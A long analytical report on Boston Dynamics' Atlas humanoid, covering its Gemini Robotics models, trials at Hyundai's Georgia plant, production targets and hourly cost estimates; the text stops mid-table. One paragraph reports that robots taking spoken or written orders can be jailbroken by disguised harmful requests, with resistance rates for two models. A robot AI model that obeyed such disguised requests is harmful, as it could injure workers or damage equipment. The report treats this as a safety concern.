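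Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics were already working together in 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* lists Boston Dynamics among the "trusted testers" who had early access to the models that year. Aaron Saunders, Boston Dynamics' former chief technology officer, had spent nearly two decades at the company before he joined DeepMind in November 2025 as vice president of robotics hardware engineering. His knowledge of how Atlas is built should make the joint work easier, and his experience could also help DeepMind with other companies' robots.

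### One model to plan, another to move

Gemini Robotics has two main models. The embodied reasoning model, or ER, takes in camera images and an instruction, plans the steps and checks whether each one succeeded. The vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns images and a short written command into movements. A smaller version of the VLA can run on the robot's own computer, without an internet connection.

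Suppose a plant's software asks Atlas for the next bracket on the assembly line's list. The job might go through the models like this:

1. The ER model finds the right bin in the camera images and divides the job into steps: walk to the bin, pick up one bracket, carry it to the rack and put it in slot four.
2. It sends the VLA the first command in words.
3. The VLA outputs target positions for the arms and hands, and a direction and speed for walking. It repeats this with new images until the step is finished.
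4. A separate controller keeps the robot balanced while it follows those targets.
5. The ER model looks at the images again. If the hand is empty, it orders another attempt. If the hand is holding a bracket, it sends the next command.

DeepMind showed a household version of this in July 2026, using Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, rather than Atlas. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how engineers told the robot to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin.

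The separate balance controller in step four comes from *CLIFT* (2026), which describes the on-device model running on Unitree's small G1 humanoid. The model makes a new plan only every 1.6 seconds, which is too slow for balance, so the researchers added a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Atlas already has good balance software, so DeepMind's models could choose its movements while Boston Dynamics' software keeps it balanced.

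### What Atlas would gain

An ER model could write the prompts that started each job in the Spot Workshop demonstration. It could also change the order of the jobs if a bin were missing or a part had fallen on the floor. It might even recognize an accident that engineers had recorded no example of recovering from, though the VLA would still need to be able to make the corrective movements.

Checking each step matters because failures add up over a long job. If a robot succeeds at each of five steps 90% of the time, it completes the whole job only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it detects every failure and gets one more try, with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job 95%. Retrying works only if the model can distinguish success from failure and the robot can recover from the first failure, such as a dropped bracket rather than a dented car door.

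In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that their model scored 91.3% at finding the moment when something happened in a video, but only 57.4% at classifying how far a task had progressed. A robot needs the second skill when a part looks nearly seated but isn't.

DeepMind's models may also make it easier to move skills between robots. Parada reports that the on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples. Boston Dynamics could use this ability for Atlas's new hand, which doesn't match the company's old recordings. But DeepMind's examples came from robots doing tabletop tasks, so Boston Dynamics would still have to test how much skill carries over to Atlas.

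"Tasks that require certain sensors the robot doesn't have are still limited," Carolina Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, told Crowe at CES, but a robot "can learn almost anything you can consistently demonstrate through teleoperation." Cameras can't always show whether a connector has clicked into place or a bolt is tight, and reasoning can't replace a missing force measurement. Demonstrating a task consistently can also be difficult, because Boston Dynamics' operators still find it hard to control how firmly Atlas grips. Parada also said that real-world data is expensive to collect, so DeepMind is looking for ways to let Atlas handle objects it has not seen before.

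### How well the models work

DeepMind published detailed success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 in July. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists most of the figures below, and eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives the success rate for precise insertion.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, Inspire hands | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
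| | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo arms, two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The two light bulb tasks are the most informative. The robot used the same hand for both, but eesel AI points out that a loose grip is enough to unscrew a bulb, while screwing one in requires keeping it aligned as it turns. Much of car assembly is like screwing in a bulb. The result fits Brooks's argument that robots do well at tasks that look difficult but need little control of force.

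The simple grippers also did better than the SharpaWave hand, which has 22 degrees of freedom, in most tests. This somewhat supports Boston Dynamics' decision to stop at four digits and 13 degrees of freedom, but the comparison is imperfect because the grippers did different tasks on a different robot.

DeepMind released the current version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on November 10, 2026. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) summarizes the company's results from more than 200 real-world tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. The success rate rose by 30 to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. These must be relative increases, since a rise of 100 percentage points would mean going from 0 to 100% success. If the baseline for sealing a ziplock bag was July's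 40%, the new rate would be between 52 and 80%, a large improvement but still too low for a production line.

DeepMind now advertises the model as having "human-level dexterity" (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*). In July, Parada called this a goal the company was still working toward. Doubling July's success rates would still leave four of the five SharpaWave tasks below 90%, whereas people rarely fail at tasks such as screwing in a light bulb.

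The result closest to Hyundai's plan comes from factories of its competitor Mercedes-Benz. On working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apollo 2 did parts sequencing, the first job planned for Atlas. It took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网 reports a 96% success rate, with the ER model tracking the job and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moving the arms and hands.

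That is much better evidence than a tied bow, because it comes from a real plant and a useful job. But DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each one took or whether it kept up with the line. At a 96% success rate, one attempt in 25 fails. If each attempt handled one part and the robot moved one part a minute, a worker would have to deal with more than two failures an hour, unless the robot corrected them itself. The brackets, like the roof moldings at CES, are also only one kind of part.

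### What had reached Spot and Atlas by December 2026

The clearest product of the partnership so far is a model that can read gauges in photographs taken by Spot. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that the previous version succeeded on 23% of a set of instrument readings, the new one on 86%, and the new one with "agentic vision" on 93%.

With agentic vision, the model zooms in on the picture, marks the needle and the nearest lines on the dial, and runs a short program to calculate the distances between them. If the needle is three-quarters of the way from 40 to 50, the reading is 47.5. A robot that read 100 gauges a day at 93% accuracy would get about seven wrong, so a plant would want a person or a second photograph to confirm any alarming value. Inspection is still a sensible place to start, because a wrong reading is easier to check than a badly fitted part.

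Hansen and Xu also show Spot fetching a snack on command, with ER 2 planning the errand. This is a joint demonstration on a Boston Dynamics robot, but Spot has at most one arm and does not need to balance on two legs.

By December 2026 the partners had published no test results or joint paper on Atlas running a Gemini model, and they had not publicly confirmed that the promised fleet had reached DeepMind. The public evidence for Gemini on humanoids comes from Atlas's competitors. Parada thanked Boston Dynamics as a partner in the July announcement, but its humanoid demonstrations used Apollo 2. The robots may well have arrived and the research may be going well, since companies often keep such work private until a launch.

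DeepMind has also warned that a person could jailbreak any robot that takes instructions in words by disguising a harmful request as a normal one. In a new DeepMind test with hundreds of disguised requests, ER 2 resisted 82%, according to 凤凰网. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general-purpose model, resisted 99.5%. A plant that used ER 2 would need other safeguards, such as limits on who can give the robot orders and a separate safety system that the model can't override.

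### Nvidia's chips and simulators

Nvidia supplies equipment for running and training the robot's policies. In March 2025 it announced that Boston Dynamics was putting Jetson Thor, Nvidia's computer for robots, into Atlas. Thor has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the large behavior model would take up less than 1% of it. That leaves room to run larger models on the robot, where a network failure can't interrupt them. But Thor can draw up to 130 watts from the battery that also powers the motors.

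Boston Dynamics also uses Isaac Lab, Nvidia's software for training many virtual robots at once on a graphics processor. Its engineers don't have to build such a system themselves, but they still have to model Atlas accurately and decide what the training should reward.

Nvidia's third contribution, GR00T, is a family of models and tools for humanoids that overlaps with what DeepMind supplies. Boston Dynamics was among the companies with early access to the first model, GR00T N1. Like Gemini Robotics, it has one part that interprets images and words and another that produces movements. Early access gives Boston Dynamics an alternative if DeepMind's models prove unsuitable or too expensive, though it doesn't mean that Atlas uses GR00T for its work.

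Nvidia's agreement with Hyundai covers much more than Atlas. After talks in Seoul on June 8, 2026, the companies expanded their plans for AI in vehicles, factories and robots. *Nvidia and Hyundai deepen their robotics push around Atlas* (Constantin, 2026) places the humanoid and a $5.9 billion "AI Valley" in South Korea at the center of the alliance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the two companies were "very very close" to industrializing robotics. Nvidia stands to sell chips to that industry, and Huang's remark included no test result or delivery date for Atlas.

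### Who does what, and who owns the data

Pipeline's *Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind Form AI Partnership* says the partnership combines Boston Dynamics' "athletic intelligence" with DeepMind's "foundational capabilities". Boston Dynamics builds the robot and teaches it to move, DeepMind works on understanding and planning, and Nvidia provides computers and simulation software. Hyundai contributes factories, parts suppliers and data.

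The first two are already starting to overlap. DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2.5 can control a humanoid "from feet to fingertips" and shift the robot's center of gravity as it steps and squats. If that works well on many robots, Boston Dynamics' skill in movement will be less of an advantage. For now, Boston Dynamics' own policies have handled heavier and more athletic work than DeepMind has shown on Apollo 2, and a factory robot that lifts 30 kilograms needs that strength and balance.

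Hyundai's most valuable contribution is its data. "No company has more real-world data than Hyundai Motor Group," Wong Jae Lee, a vice president in its manufacturing division, said at CES. Crowe said data from Hyundai's factories will go to the training center in Georgia. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) describes a plan to collect data from manufacturing, logistics and sales, use it to train AI and put the results into products.

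The partners have not said who will own Atlas's recordings, or whether DeepMind may use them to train models for other customers. If it may, data from Hyundai's plants could improve a robot at Mercedes-Benz, and Mercedes-Benz's data could improve Atlas. If each carmaker's data stays separate, Hyundai keeps its advantage, but DeepMind's models train on less varied data. Another carmaker is also involved, because Toyota's research institute helped develop Atlas's large behavior model. Crowe wrote in January that it was unclear how the DeepMind partnership would affect that work.

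## Atlas at the Georgia plant: the 2025 trial and the training center

Atlas first worked outside the laboratory in October 2025, at the Metaplant, Hyundai's car factory near Savannah, Georgia. In 2026 Hyundai opened a training center for the robot on the same site. Atlas's main job in both places is parts sequencing.

A car plant needs sequencing because it builds several models and trim levels on one line, so neighboring cars often take different versions of the same part. Jackowski, in *Getting Real with Humanoids*, explains the job using engine covers:

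1. Suppliers deliver the covers in containers, each holding a single variant.
2. The plant's software lists the covers that the next cars need, for example A, C, A, B.
3. A worker takes an A from its container and puts it in the first slot of a dolly, a rack on wheels, then puts a C in the second slot, and so on.
4. The full dolly goes to the line, where installers take the covers in order as the cars arrive.

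An ordinary robot arm could handle the changing order, since software can send it to any container on a list, but the parts and their packaging are harder. According to Jackowski, a complete solution has to handle thousands of parts of different sizes, weights and irregular shapes. Many sit in dark compartments whose walls block the view, some near the floor and others at the top of the container. The layout also changes as new containers arrive and full dollies leave. Engineers could build a fixed station for engine covers, but they would need different grippers for strut assemblies, which are heavy suspension parts, and might have to rebuild the station for the next car model.

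People also dislike the work, which involves a lot of lifting, squatting and twisting. Aya Durbin, Atlas's product director, says managers tell her that new hires for such jobs quit after two weeks (Association for Advancing Automation, *Aya Durbin on What It Will Actually Take to Deploy Atlas*, 2026).

Sequencing is a suitable first job for Atlas because the plant has time to correct mistakes. Suppose a line builds 40 cars an hour and a dolly holds 20 covers. A full dolly lasts half an hour, so if Atlas stops, a worker can take over before the line runs out. A barcode check at the dolly can also catch a wrong cover before anyone fits it. A robot that installed the covers on the line would have only 90 seconds per car. The extra time doesn't help with errors that nobody notices, though. If Atlas skips one cover and puts the next one in its slot, that cover and every later one on the dolly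 will be matched to the wrong car.

Boston Dynamics filmed the prototype doing the engine-cover job in 2024. According to the company, the robot received a list of bin locations and chose its own movements, without teleoperation. Popular Science's *Oh good, the humanoid robots are working on their own* describes a moment when Atlas seemed to misjudge the angle of a cover while loading it. Boston Dynamics says the robot can detect and react to a failed insertion using cameras and its senses of force and body position. A factory robot needs that ability as much as a good grip, but the company had chosen the parts and set up the room for the video.

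### The roof-rack trial

In the 2025 trial, Atlas did the same kind of work in a real plant, sorting roof racks for the assembly line. The Decoder dates the trial to October and identifies the robot as the research model, so this was the prototype Atlas. eWeek reports that the robot worked in the plant's parts warehouse, not beside the moving cars.

A *60 Minutes* crew filmed the work while plant employees watched. Jackowski told the program that this was the first time Atlas had left the laboratory to do real work. According to The Robot Report, the robot "practiced" sorting the racks without human help. Weindl, in *Atlas sorts car parts*, writes that it worked "largely without human assistance" and describes Atlas as a research project that was not ready for industrial use. The two accounts may describe the same performance, but the difference matters to a factory, which would have to pay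 for any human help.

Neither account gives the robot's speed compared with a worker's, its error rate, the number of hours it ran or how often someone had to step in. It is also unclear whether workers later fitted the sorted racks to cars. A robot that misplaces one rack in 20 still has a 60% chance of sorting ten in a row correctly (0.95¹⁰), so a short television clip of error-free work could come from a robot that is far too unreliable for production.

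The trial showed that Atlas could do some sequencing in a building that Boston Dynamics had not designed for it. This was an advance on the 2024 video, and it fulfilled Jackowski's promise, made earlier in 2025, to start testing in Hyundai facilities that year. But Boston Dynamics exaggerated when it later described the trial as "a completed deployment". To most factory managers, a deployed robot does a job every day and the plant relies on it. Atlas was there temporarily, and the plant could have run without it.

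Jackowski's standard is stricter. He writes that a robot isn't valuable if it often needs help from a person, damages parts or takes painstaking programming for every unusual case. The first two conditions are easy to measure, and Boston Dynamics must have at least a rough idea of the results from October 2025, but it has not published them.

Finding work for a new robot at the Metaplant is also unusually hard because the plant already has so many robots. The Robot Report counted more than 1,000 industrial robots there alongside nearly 1,500 employees. Hansen (2026), in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*, describes long stretches of production where cars are built with nobody in sight, and self-driving carriers that move finished vehicles at the end of the line. The jobs left for Atlas therefore tend to be those that are awkward to automate. Hyundai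 was also preparing a second shift and a second production line there in 2026, which would give a reliable sequencing robot more hours of work each day.

### The training center

Hyundai built the training center, RMAC, so that Atlas could make mistakes away from production. According to Manufacturing Dive, the center is meant to simulate factory conditions, train robots, collect data and test the robots before they start commercial work. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that the center began pilot operation in June 2026 and full operation on September 22. Atlas is learning there to prepare materials for the plant's logistics and to sequence parts.

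The building contains car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches arranged much as in a plant. In the September documentary, The Korea Daily saw Atlas picking up parts at a workbench and carrying them elsewhere, and two of the robots moving around the same vehicle. Researchers stood right beside them, watching monitors.

Two robots working around one car is a harder test than one robot working at a rack. Each has to avoid the other's arms and load, and if one stops, the other may have to wait or go around it. In the same film, Atlas lifts a wheel, which is closer than sorting roof racks to the assembly jobs that Hyundai wants to give the robot later. This shows that the center is already preparing for those jobs, but not that Atlas has mastered sequencing.

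Trainers at the center teleoperate Atlas to record demonstrations, according to 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). A clip filmed there may therefore show Atlas controlled by a trainer rather than by a trained policy.

Hyundai wants to combine the recordings from RMAC with data from its working factories and keep retraining the robots on both, according to Automotive Logistics. If Atlas kept dropping a certain strut on a night shift, for example, trainers could set up the same container at RMAC, record good ways to pick up the part, retrain the policy and test it before sending it back to the plant. The factory half of this system can't operate until Atlas works regular shifts, so for now trainers have to guess which failures to prepare for.

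Hyundai already plans to replace the building with one about ten times as large on the same site, due in 2027. The extra space would let trainers work on many tasks at once and reproduce longer routes between shelves and the line. Hyundai has not published the floor area of either building.

The size of the "fleet" that Boston Dynamics promised to RMAC is just as vague. The film and Hyundai's photographs show more than one Atlas there, but by December neither company had published a count or any performance figures from the center.

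Durbin nonetheless said in June that Atlas was already doing this type of work and that Boston Dynamics "could pilot right now", but had chosen to wait until 2028 so that it could start with harder and more useful jobs. She said the remaining work was to improve performance and reliability, add features and deal with exceptions, such as an empty container or a part without a barcode. Her description may be accurate, but it understates the remaining work, because sorting parts correctly under good conditions is only the first step in a factory application and handling the exceptions often takes longer.

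### The GlobalFoundries tests

The first tests of Atlas outside the car industry will take place at GlobalFoundries, an American company that manufactures chips designed by others. Boston Dynamics announced the agreement on November 17, 2026. Testing will start in early 2027, according to the Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) and Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). The Korea Daily's headline is less accurate than Evertiq's because it includes "Deployed to Semiconductor Factory", and its photo caption says that testing was already underway.

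The tests are also at an earlier stage than the word "deployed" implies. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that engineers will first work out which jobs a humanoid could do in a chip plant and what the plant would have to change, and only then start training Atlas on particular tasks. The companies have not named any of those tasks or said how many robots are involved, according to 凤凰网. This fits Durbin's timetable, in which pilots at customers' sites begin in 2028.

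A chip plant is an unusual second site for a robot built to lift 50 kilograms. The South Korean news site iNews24 expects the tests to focus on whether Atlas can move and work there reliably, given the strict cleanliness and safety rules and the dense layout of equipment and pipes. Moving joints can shed particles, which ruin chips, and a 90-kilogram robot could do very expensive damage if it fell against a production machine. The service areas under the production floor, which hold pumps and other support equipment, would be a lower-risk place to begin.

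GlobalFoundries already uses Boston Dynamics' Spot robot in those areas, and has used it in Vermont for more than four years. Two Spots in Singapore have walked about 900 kilometers since April and carried out more than 90,000 inspections, with a mission success rate of 99%. The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026) is mainly about the plan to use Spot at more of the company's plants, which the word "deploy" in the title describes accurately.

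The 99% figure is for Spot alone and is a poor guide to Atlas. Spot inspects equipment, so it seldom has to touch anything and can retake a blurred reading. Atlas would have to grip, carry and place objects, which may break if dropped. Spot's record is still a useful model for reporting, because Boston Dynamics and its customer published the number of robots, the period, the distance, the number of inspections and the success rate. They could do the same for Atlas once it has a regular job.

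### What a plant manager would need to know

Before Atlas takes over a station on a live line, it would have to pass a site acceptance test, in which the customer checks the robot at the actual workplace against agreed targets. Durbin lists throughput, reliability and return on investment among the things Boston Dynamics wants to get right for its first customers. For a sequencing station, the manager would need at least these measurements:

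| Measurement | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Throughput | correct parts per hour over whole shifts, including pauses and battery exchanges |
| Errors caught | wrong or badly placed parts that the robot or a barcode check finds |
| Errors missed | wrong parts that reach an installer |
| Damage | scratched, bent or dropped parts per 1,000 |
| Interventions | calls for help per hour, and the minutes each one takes |
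| Downtime | hours lost to faults, falls and repairs |
| Time to add a part | days from the first demonstration to a passed test |

Atlas wouldn't need to be as fast as a person to supply the hypothetical line of 40 cars an hour. If it placed a cover every 60 seconds, it would fill 60 slots an hour, which leaves some time for pauses. But a worker who needed only 40 seconds could fill 90 slots an hour, enough for two such lines, which would use 80 covers an hour. The plant would need two of the slower robots to replace that worker.

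Whether Atlas saves any labor could depend on how often it needs help. If each call for help takes three minutes, a robot that needs help with 2% of the covers takes up 2.4 minutes of an attendant's time per hour, so one attendant could look after at most 25 robots. If it needs help with 20%, the attendant can manage only two. At the 96% success rate that DeepMind announced for Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz, the limit would be 12 if every failure needed a person.

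The test for missed errors takes the longest. Over two shifts, or 16 hours, the line uses 640 covers. One wrong cover in 1,000 would mean about three a week, each of which could hold up an installer or send a finished car back for rework. To show that its true error rate is lower, Atlas would need about 3,000 attempts without a mistake, the same as any new policy, which would take almost five days of two-shift work. The test should run under ordinary conditions, with badly packed containers, damaged labels and people walking past. An engineer may stand by for safety, but the plant should count every time that person touches the robot or its controls.

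Durbin says that connecting Atlas to a plant's computers can mean months of work for a customer's IT staff, although she hopes that each company will have to do it only once.

Adding parts, by contrast, never stops, because carmakers keep changing their models. If a plant had 1,000 kinds of parts to sequence and each took one working day to teach and test, a single training station would need about four years. Ten stations could finish in five months. Many parts are similar, so one policy may cover several with little extra training, and the total could be much lower. RMAC could measure the training time for a new part now by giving Atlas one it has never handled and counting the days until it meets the plant's targets.

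## Hyundai's plan for 2028 and after

Hyundai wants Atlas to start its first regular job in 2028, sequencing parts at the Metaplant, and then move on to harder work and other plants. The group announced most of this timetable on January 5, 2026, the day of the stage show. Hyundai's sister carmaker, Kia (2026), added its Georgia plant to the plan in April, and the group presented the volumes to investors in Boston in May.

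| Promised date | Promise | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Parts sequencing at the Metaplant | Hyundai Motor Group, January 2026 |
| 2028 | Capacity to build 30,000 robots a year | Hyundai Motor Group, January and May 2026 |
| 2028 | A US plant for more than 350,000 actuators a year | Hyundai Motor Group, May 2026 |
| 2029 | Atlas at Kia's Georgia plant | Kia, April 2026 |
| By 2030 | Assembly of components | Hyundai Motor Group, January 2026 |
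| "Over time" | Heavy, repetitive and more complex work | Hyundai Motor Group, January 2026 |
| None | More than 25,000 Atlas robots in Hyundai and Kia plants | Hyundai Motor Group, May 2026 |

Kia's date is probably in the second half of 2029, the period given in The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*. The dates are also conditional, because Hyundai Motor Group said in its January statement that it would expand the use of Atlas through "process-by-process validation". If Atlas fails testing for a job, Hyundai can delay that job without formally breaking its commitment.

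### 30,000, 25,000 and the robots that exist

Hyundai plans to launch a new robot factory in 2028 with an initial capacity of 30,000 units a year, but not all of them would be Atlas. The slides that Hyundai Motor Group (2026) showed investors call it a "Mass Production Facility for Diverse Robots". Some news reports, including Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028*, assign the whole capacity to Atlas.

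Hyundai and Kia plan to use 25,000 Atlas robots themselves. The slides call this "captive demand" and give no date. Lee reported in September that the robots would go to plants around the world "over the next few years". The eWeek headline *Hyundai Plans 25,000 ‘Atlas’ Humanoid Robots for Factories by 2028* mistakenly gives the year of the factory's launch as the date for the whole fleet. A subheading in 설 (2026), *공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI*, has the same error, although the article describes a gradual rollout.

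A fleet of 25,000 robots in 2028 would make little sense anyway. The Metaplant, the only plant with a 2028 date, had nearly 1,500 employees, according to The Robot Report. If all of the robots went there, it would have about 17 per employee. Spread over the group's 139 manufacturing sites, they would average about 180 per site. That is much more plausible, but it would require Atlas to do many jobs besides sequencing.

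Boston Dynamics has not published how many product Atlas robots it has built. The number is probably small, since the group plans to have the main parts ready for mass production only in 2027 (권, 2026, *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다*). Boston Dynamics deployed just over 500 robots of all kinds in 2025, after years of making Spot and Stretch, and the planned factory would have 60 times that output.

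In October, 권 also reported, citing industry sources, that Boston Dynamics had chosen its main suppliers and ordered parts for 10,000 Atlas robots. The company has not confirmed this. An order of that size would be a large financial commitment, but suppliers could deliver the parts over several years.

### A factory without an address

The robot factory is still only a plan. An official told Lee in September that the group was "planning a new U.S. production facility", and by December 2026 Hyundai had announced neither a site nor the start of construction. Axios places the factory at the Metaplant, which would make sense because the first robots will work there, but Hyundai's January statement says only that the factory will be in the United States. The May slides place the training center at the Metaplant but give no location for the factory.

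A launch in 2028 is still possible. Hyundai broke ground on the Metaplant in October 2022 and built the first cars there two years later. A robot factory needs no paint shop or large presses and could go into an existing building. If it took as long to build as the Metaplant, though, Hyundai would have to start by the end of 2026 to open it by the end of 2028.

The factory may also not run at full capacity as soon as it opens. At 30,000 robots a year, it would take ten months to build 25,000. If output instead rose steadily from zero to that rate over two years, it would take about 22 months, even if the factory built only Atlas robots. A factory that opened in mid-2028 would then finish the 25,000th robot in spring 2030.

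None of this has to delay the first job, because a few sequencing stations at the Metaplant need dozens of robots at most, and Boston Dynamics can build those in Boston.

### Who supplies what

Hyundai Motor and Kia provide the plants, the production data and the first orders. Hyundai Glovis organizes the logistics and the supply chain. Hyundai Mobis makes the actuators and has more left to do before 2028 than any other affiliate.

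Mobis has won the entire order for Atlas's actuators, and revenue could begin in 2027, according to Financial News (2026). 인사이트's *2028년 미국 공장에 투입되는 아틀라스... 현대모비스가 '움직임' 책임진다* (2026) reports from Mobis's October earnings call that the company would start making prototypes in November at its research center in Uiwang, South Korea. Mobis expects to begin supplying the actuators only in 2028, after testing their performance and reliability with Boston Dynamics.

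The robots built so far therefore presumably use actuators from another source. If so, the experience Boston Dynamics is gaining with them at the training center is weak evidence of how long the Mobis actuators will last. Actuators of the same design can wear differently if their makers use different bearings, gear finishes or lubricants. Mobis has about a year and a half to find such problems.

Other parts come from outside the group. 권 lists Samsung SDI and LG Energy Solution for batteries, BH EVS for charging equipment, and MCNEX and Cammsys for the cameras in the hands. Mobis and Namuga are among the suppliers of the main camera in the head, and Nvidia supplies the computer chip. Most of these firms already make parts in large numbers for cars or phones, so they should be able to make enough for Atlas, but the parts still have to survive the vibration and knocks of a walking robot.

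### Ten actuators or thirty?

Atlas must need more than the ten or so actuators given in several reports, because its two legs alone need about twelve. The reported figure may come from dividing the planned output of the actuator plant by that of the robot factory. eWeek and heise online's *Hyundai to deploy 25,000 Atlas robots from Boston Dynamics in factories* put the plant's output at 300,000 or more a year, which would be ten for each of 30,000 robots. Hyundai's slide gives a higher figure, "350,000 + units/year", or nearly twelve per robot.

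Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, probably about 30 of them outside the hands. With one actuator for each degree of freedom, 30,000 Atlas robots would need the following:

| Actuators counted | Per robot | Needed for 30,000 robots | Robots that 350,000 actuators could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body only | about 30 | 900,000 | about 11,700 |
| Body and hands | 56 | 1,680,000 | 6,250 |

The figure of 350,000 actuators probably covers only the robot's body, since Mobis has already won the order for the actuators but is still developing the hand with Boston Dynamics, according to iNews24. Even with the hands excluded, the plant could equip fewer than 12,000 Atlas robots a year. Hyundai may intend to expand the actuator plant later, import more actuators from South Korea, or use much of the robot factory for other machines. heise online notes that Mobis might also sell actuators to other companies,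 which would leave even fewer for Atlas.

A smaller first stage would fit the reported parts order well, since 10,000 robots with 30 body actuators each would need 300,000 actuators in total. If the actuator plant limits production, building 25,000 Atlas robots would take about 26 months at full output instead of ten. Hyundai could settle this by publishing how many actuators each robot has.

### The $26 billion and the rental plan

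Most of Hyundai's $26 billion investment in the United States is for things other than robots. The investment covers four years from 2025 and expands an earlier $21 billion plan. *Hyundai Investing $21B to Boost U.S. Automotive Production* (2025) lists $9 billion of that earlier plan for the capacity to build 1.2 million vehicles a year, and $6 billion for local sourcing, including parts for electric vehicles. A steel mill in Louisiana will cost $5.8 billion, according to Hyundai Motor Group's *Hyundai Steel Celebrates Louisiana EAF Steel Mill Project Launch*. The $26 billion also includes the robot factory, but Hyundai has not published the factory's budget.

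Hyundai also wants to rent out robots, a model it calls robots as a service. Customers pay a subscription, which also covers maintenance, software updates and remote monitoring. Hyundai says DHL, Nestlé and the shipping company Maersk already use the model, but it has not published terms for Atlas.

Renting would appeal to customers mainly because it reduces their risk. If a rented Atlas wears out after two years, Hyundai bears the loss. A $130,000 robot that lasts five years and needs upkeep worth 10% of its price each year would have to bring in $3,250 a month to cover those costs. A $300,000 robot would have to bring in $7,500. Hyundai would also have to pay for the robots long before the fees repaid it, which a carmaker can afford more easily than a young robotics company.

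### What an hour of Atlas's work might cost

A plant manager cares less about the price of the robot than about the cost of an hour of useful work. A simple estimate is:

cost per hour = [(price ÷ years of life + yearly upkeep) ÷ hours per year + human help] ÷ speed

Speed here is the robot's output divided by a worker's, so a robot that sorts half as many parts has a speed of 0.5. The result is the cost of having the robot do what a worker does in an hour.

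Boston Dynamics has published none of these inputs. The example uses a price of $130,000, the lower of the outside estimates for early robots. The other inputs are assumptions: a five-year life, 4,000 working hours a year (two shifts), annual upkeep of 10% of the price, and one attendant per ten robots, paid $40 an hour. If Atlas works as fast as a person, it costs ($26,000 + $13,000) ÷ 4,000 + $4 = $13.75 an hour. The estimate excludes electricity, which would add only about five cents an hour if the robot draws half a kilowatt.

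The table makes one assumption at a time twice as bad:

| Assumption | From | To | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with a worker | 100% | 50% | $27.50 |
| Purchase price | $130,000 | $260,000 | $23.50 |
| Working hours per year | 4,000 | 2,000 | $23.50 |
| Working life | 5 years | 2.5 years | $20.25 |
| Robots per attendant | 10 | 5 | $17.75 |
| Yearly upkeep | $13,000 | $26,000 | $17.00 |

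Speed matters most because a slow robot makes everything else more expensive, including the attendant. Price and working hours come next. A robot that's twice the price costs no more per hour if it works twice as many hours, so the second shift at the Metaplant is very important to the plan.

Atlas's need for help could matter even more than its speed, because nobody outside the companies knows how much help it needs. If one attendant can look after only two robots, the cost rises to $29.75 an hour. Two-thirds of that is the attendant's pay, while the robot's purchase price accounts for $6.50.

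The robot could also become much cheaper. The Asia Business Daily puts the production cost at $140,000 initially and $30,000 once Boston Dynamics has built more than 50,000 robots, and The Investor attributes similar figures to industry estimates. If Hyundai could buy at $30,000, the cost in the example would be $6.25 an hour. But Hyundai and Kia themselves need only about half of those 50,000 robots, so the group would need outside customers, or a second round of orders from its own plants, to reach that volume.

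The forecast is also optimistic about how fast costs fall. The cost per robot has to drop by 24% with every doubling of total production if $140,000 is the cost of the 1,000th robot, or by 48% if it is the cost of the 10,000th. Solar panels, a famous case of falling costs, became roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling.

An analyst's forecast for Mobis supports the same conclusion. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Mobis Co-Develops Atlas Technology* cites an estimate that 350,000 actuators would bring in 525 billion won in 2028, or 1.5 million won (about $1,000) each. Thirty would cost about $30,000, as much as the whole robot is supposed to cost later. The analyst also expects high margins for Mobis, but McMaster has said Mobis will produce the actuators at cost. If McMaster is right, the actuators will be cheaper, but Mobis's shareholders will earn little from them.

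### Would Atlas pay for itself in two years?

The evidence for Boston Dynamics' promise that Atlas will pay for itself within two years comes from other robots. Hyundai's investor slides put the phrase "Averaging 2 year ROI payback" next to Boston Dynamics' 500 or more existing customers, who use Spot and Stretch. Spot saves money by finding faults before a machine breaks down, and one early warning in a chip plant can be worth more than the robot. Atlas will instead have to recover its cost through steady work sorting parts.

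Testing the claim with the estimate above requires another assumption, that each hour of a worker's time costs the plant $40. Working two shifts a day for a year, an Atlas as fast as a worker would save $160,000 in labor. Subtracting $13,000 for upkeep and $16,000 for its share of an attendant's pay leaves $131,000, so a $130,000 robot would pay for itself in one year.

| Price and shifts | As fast as a worker | Two-thirds as fast | Half as fast |
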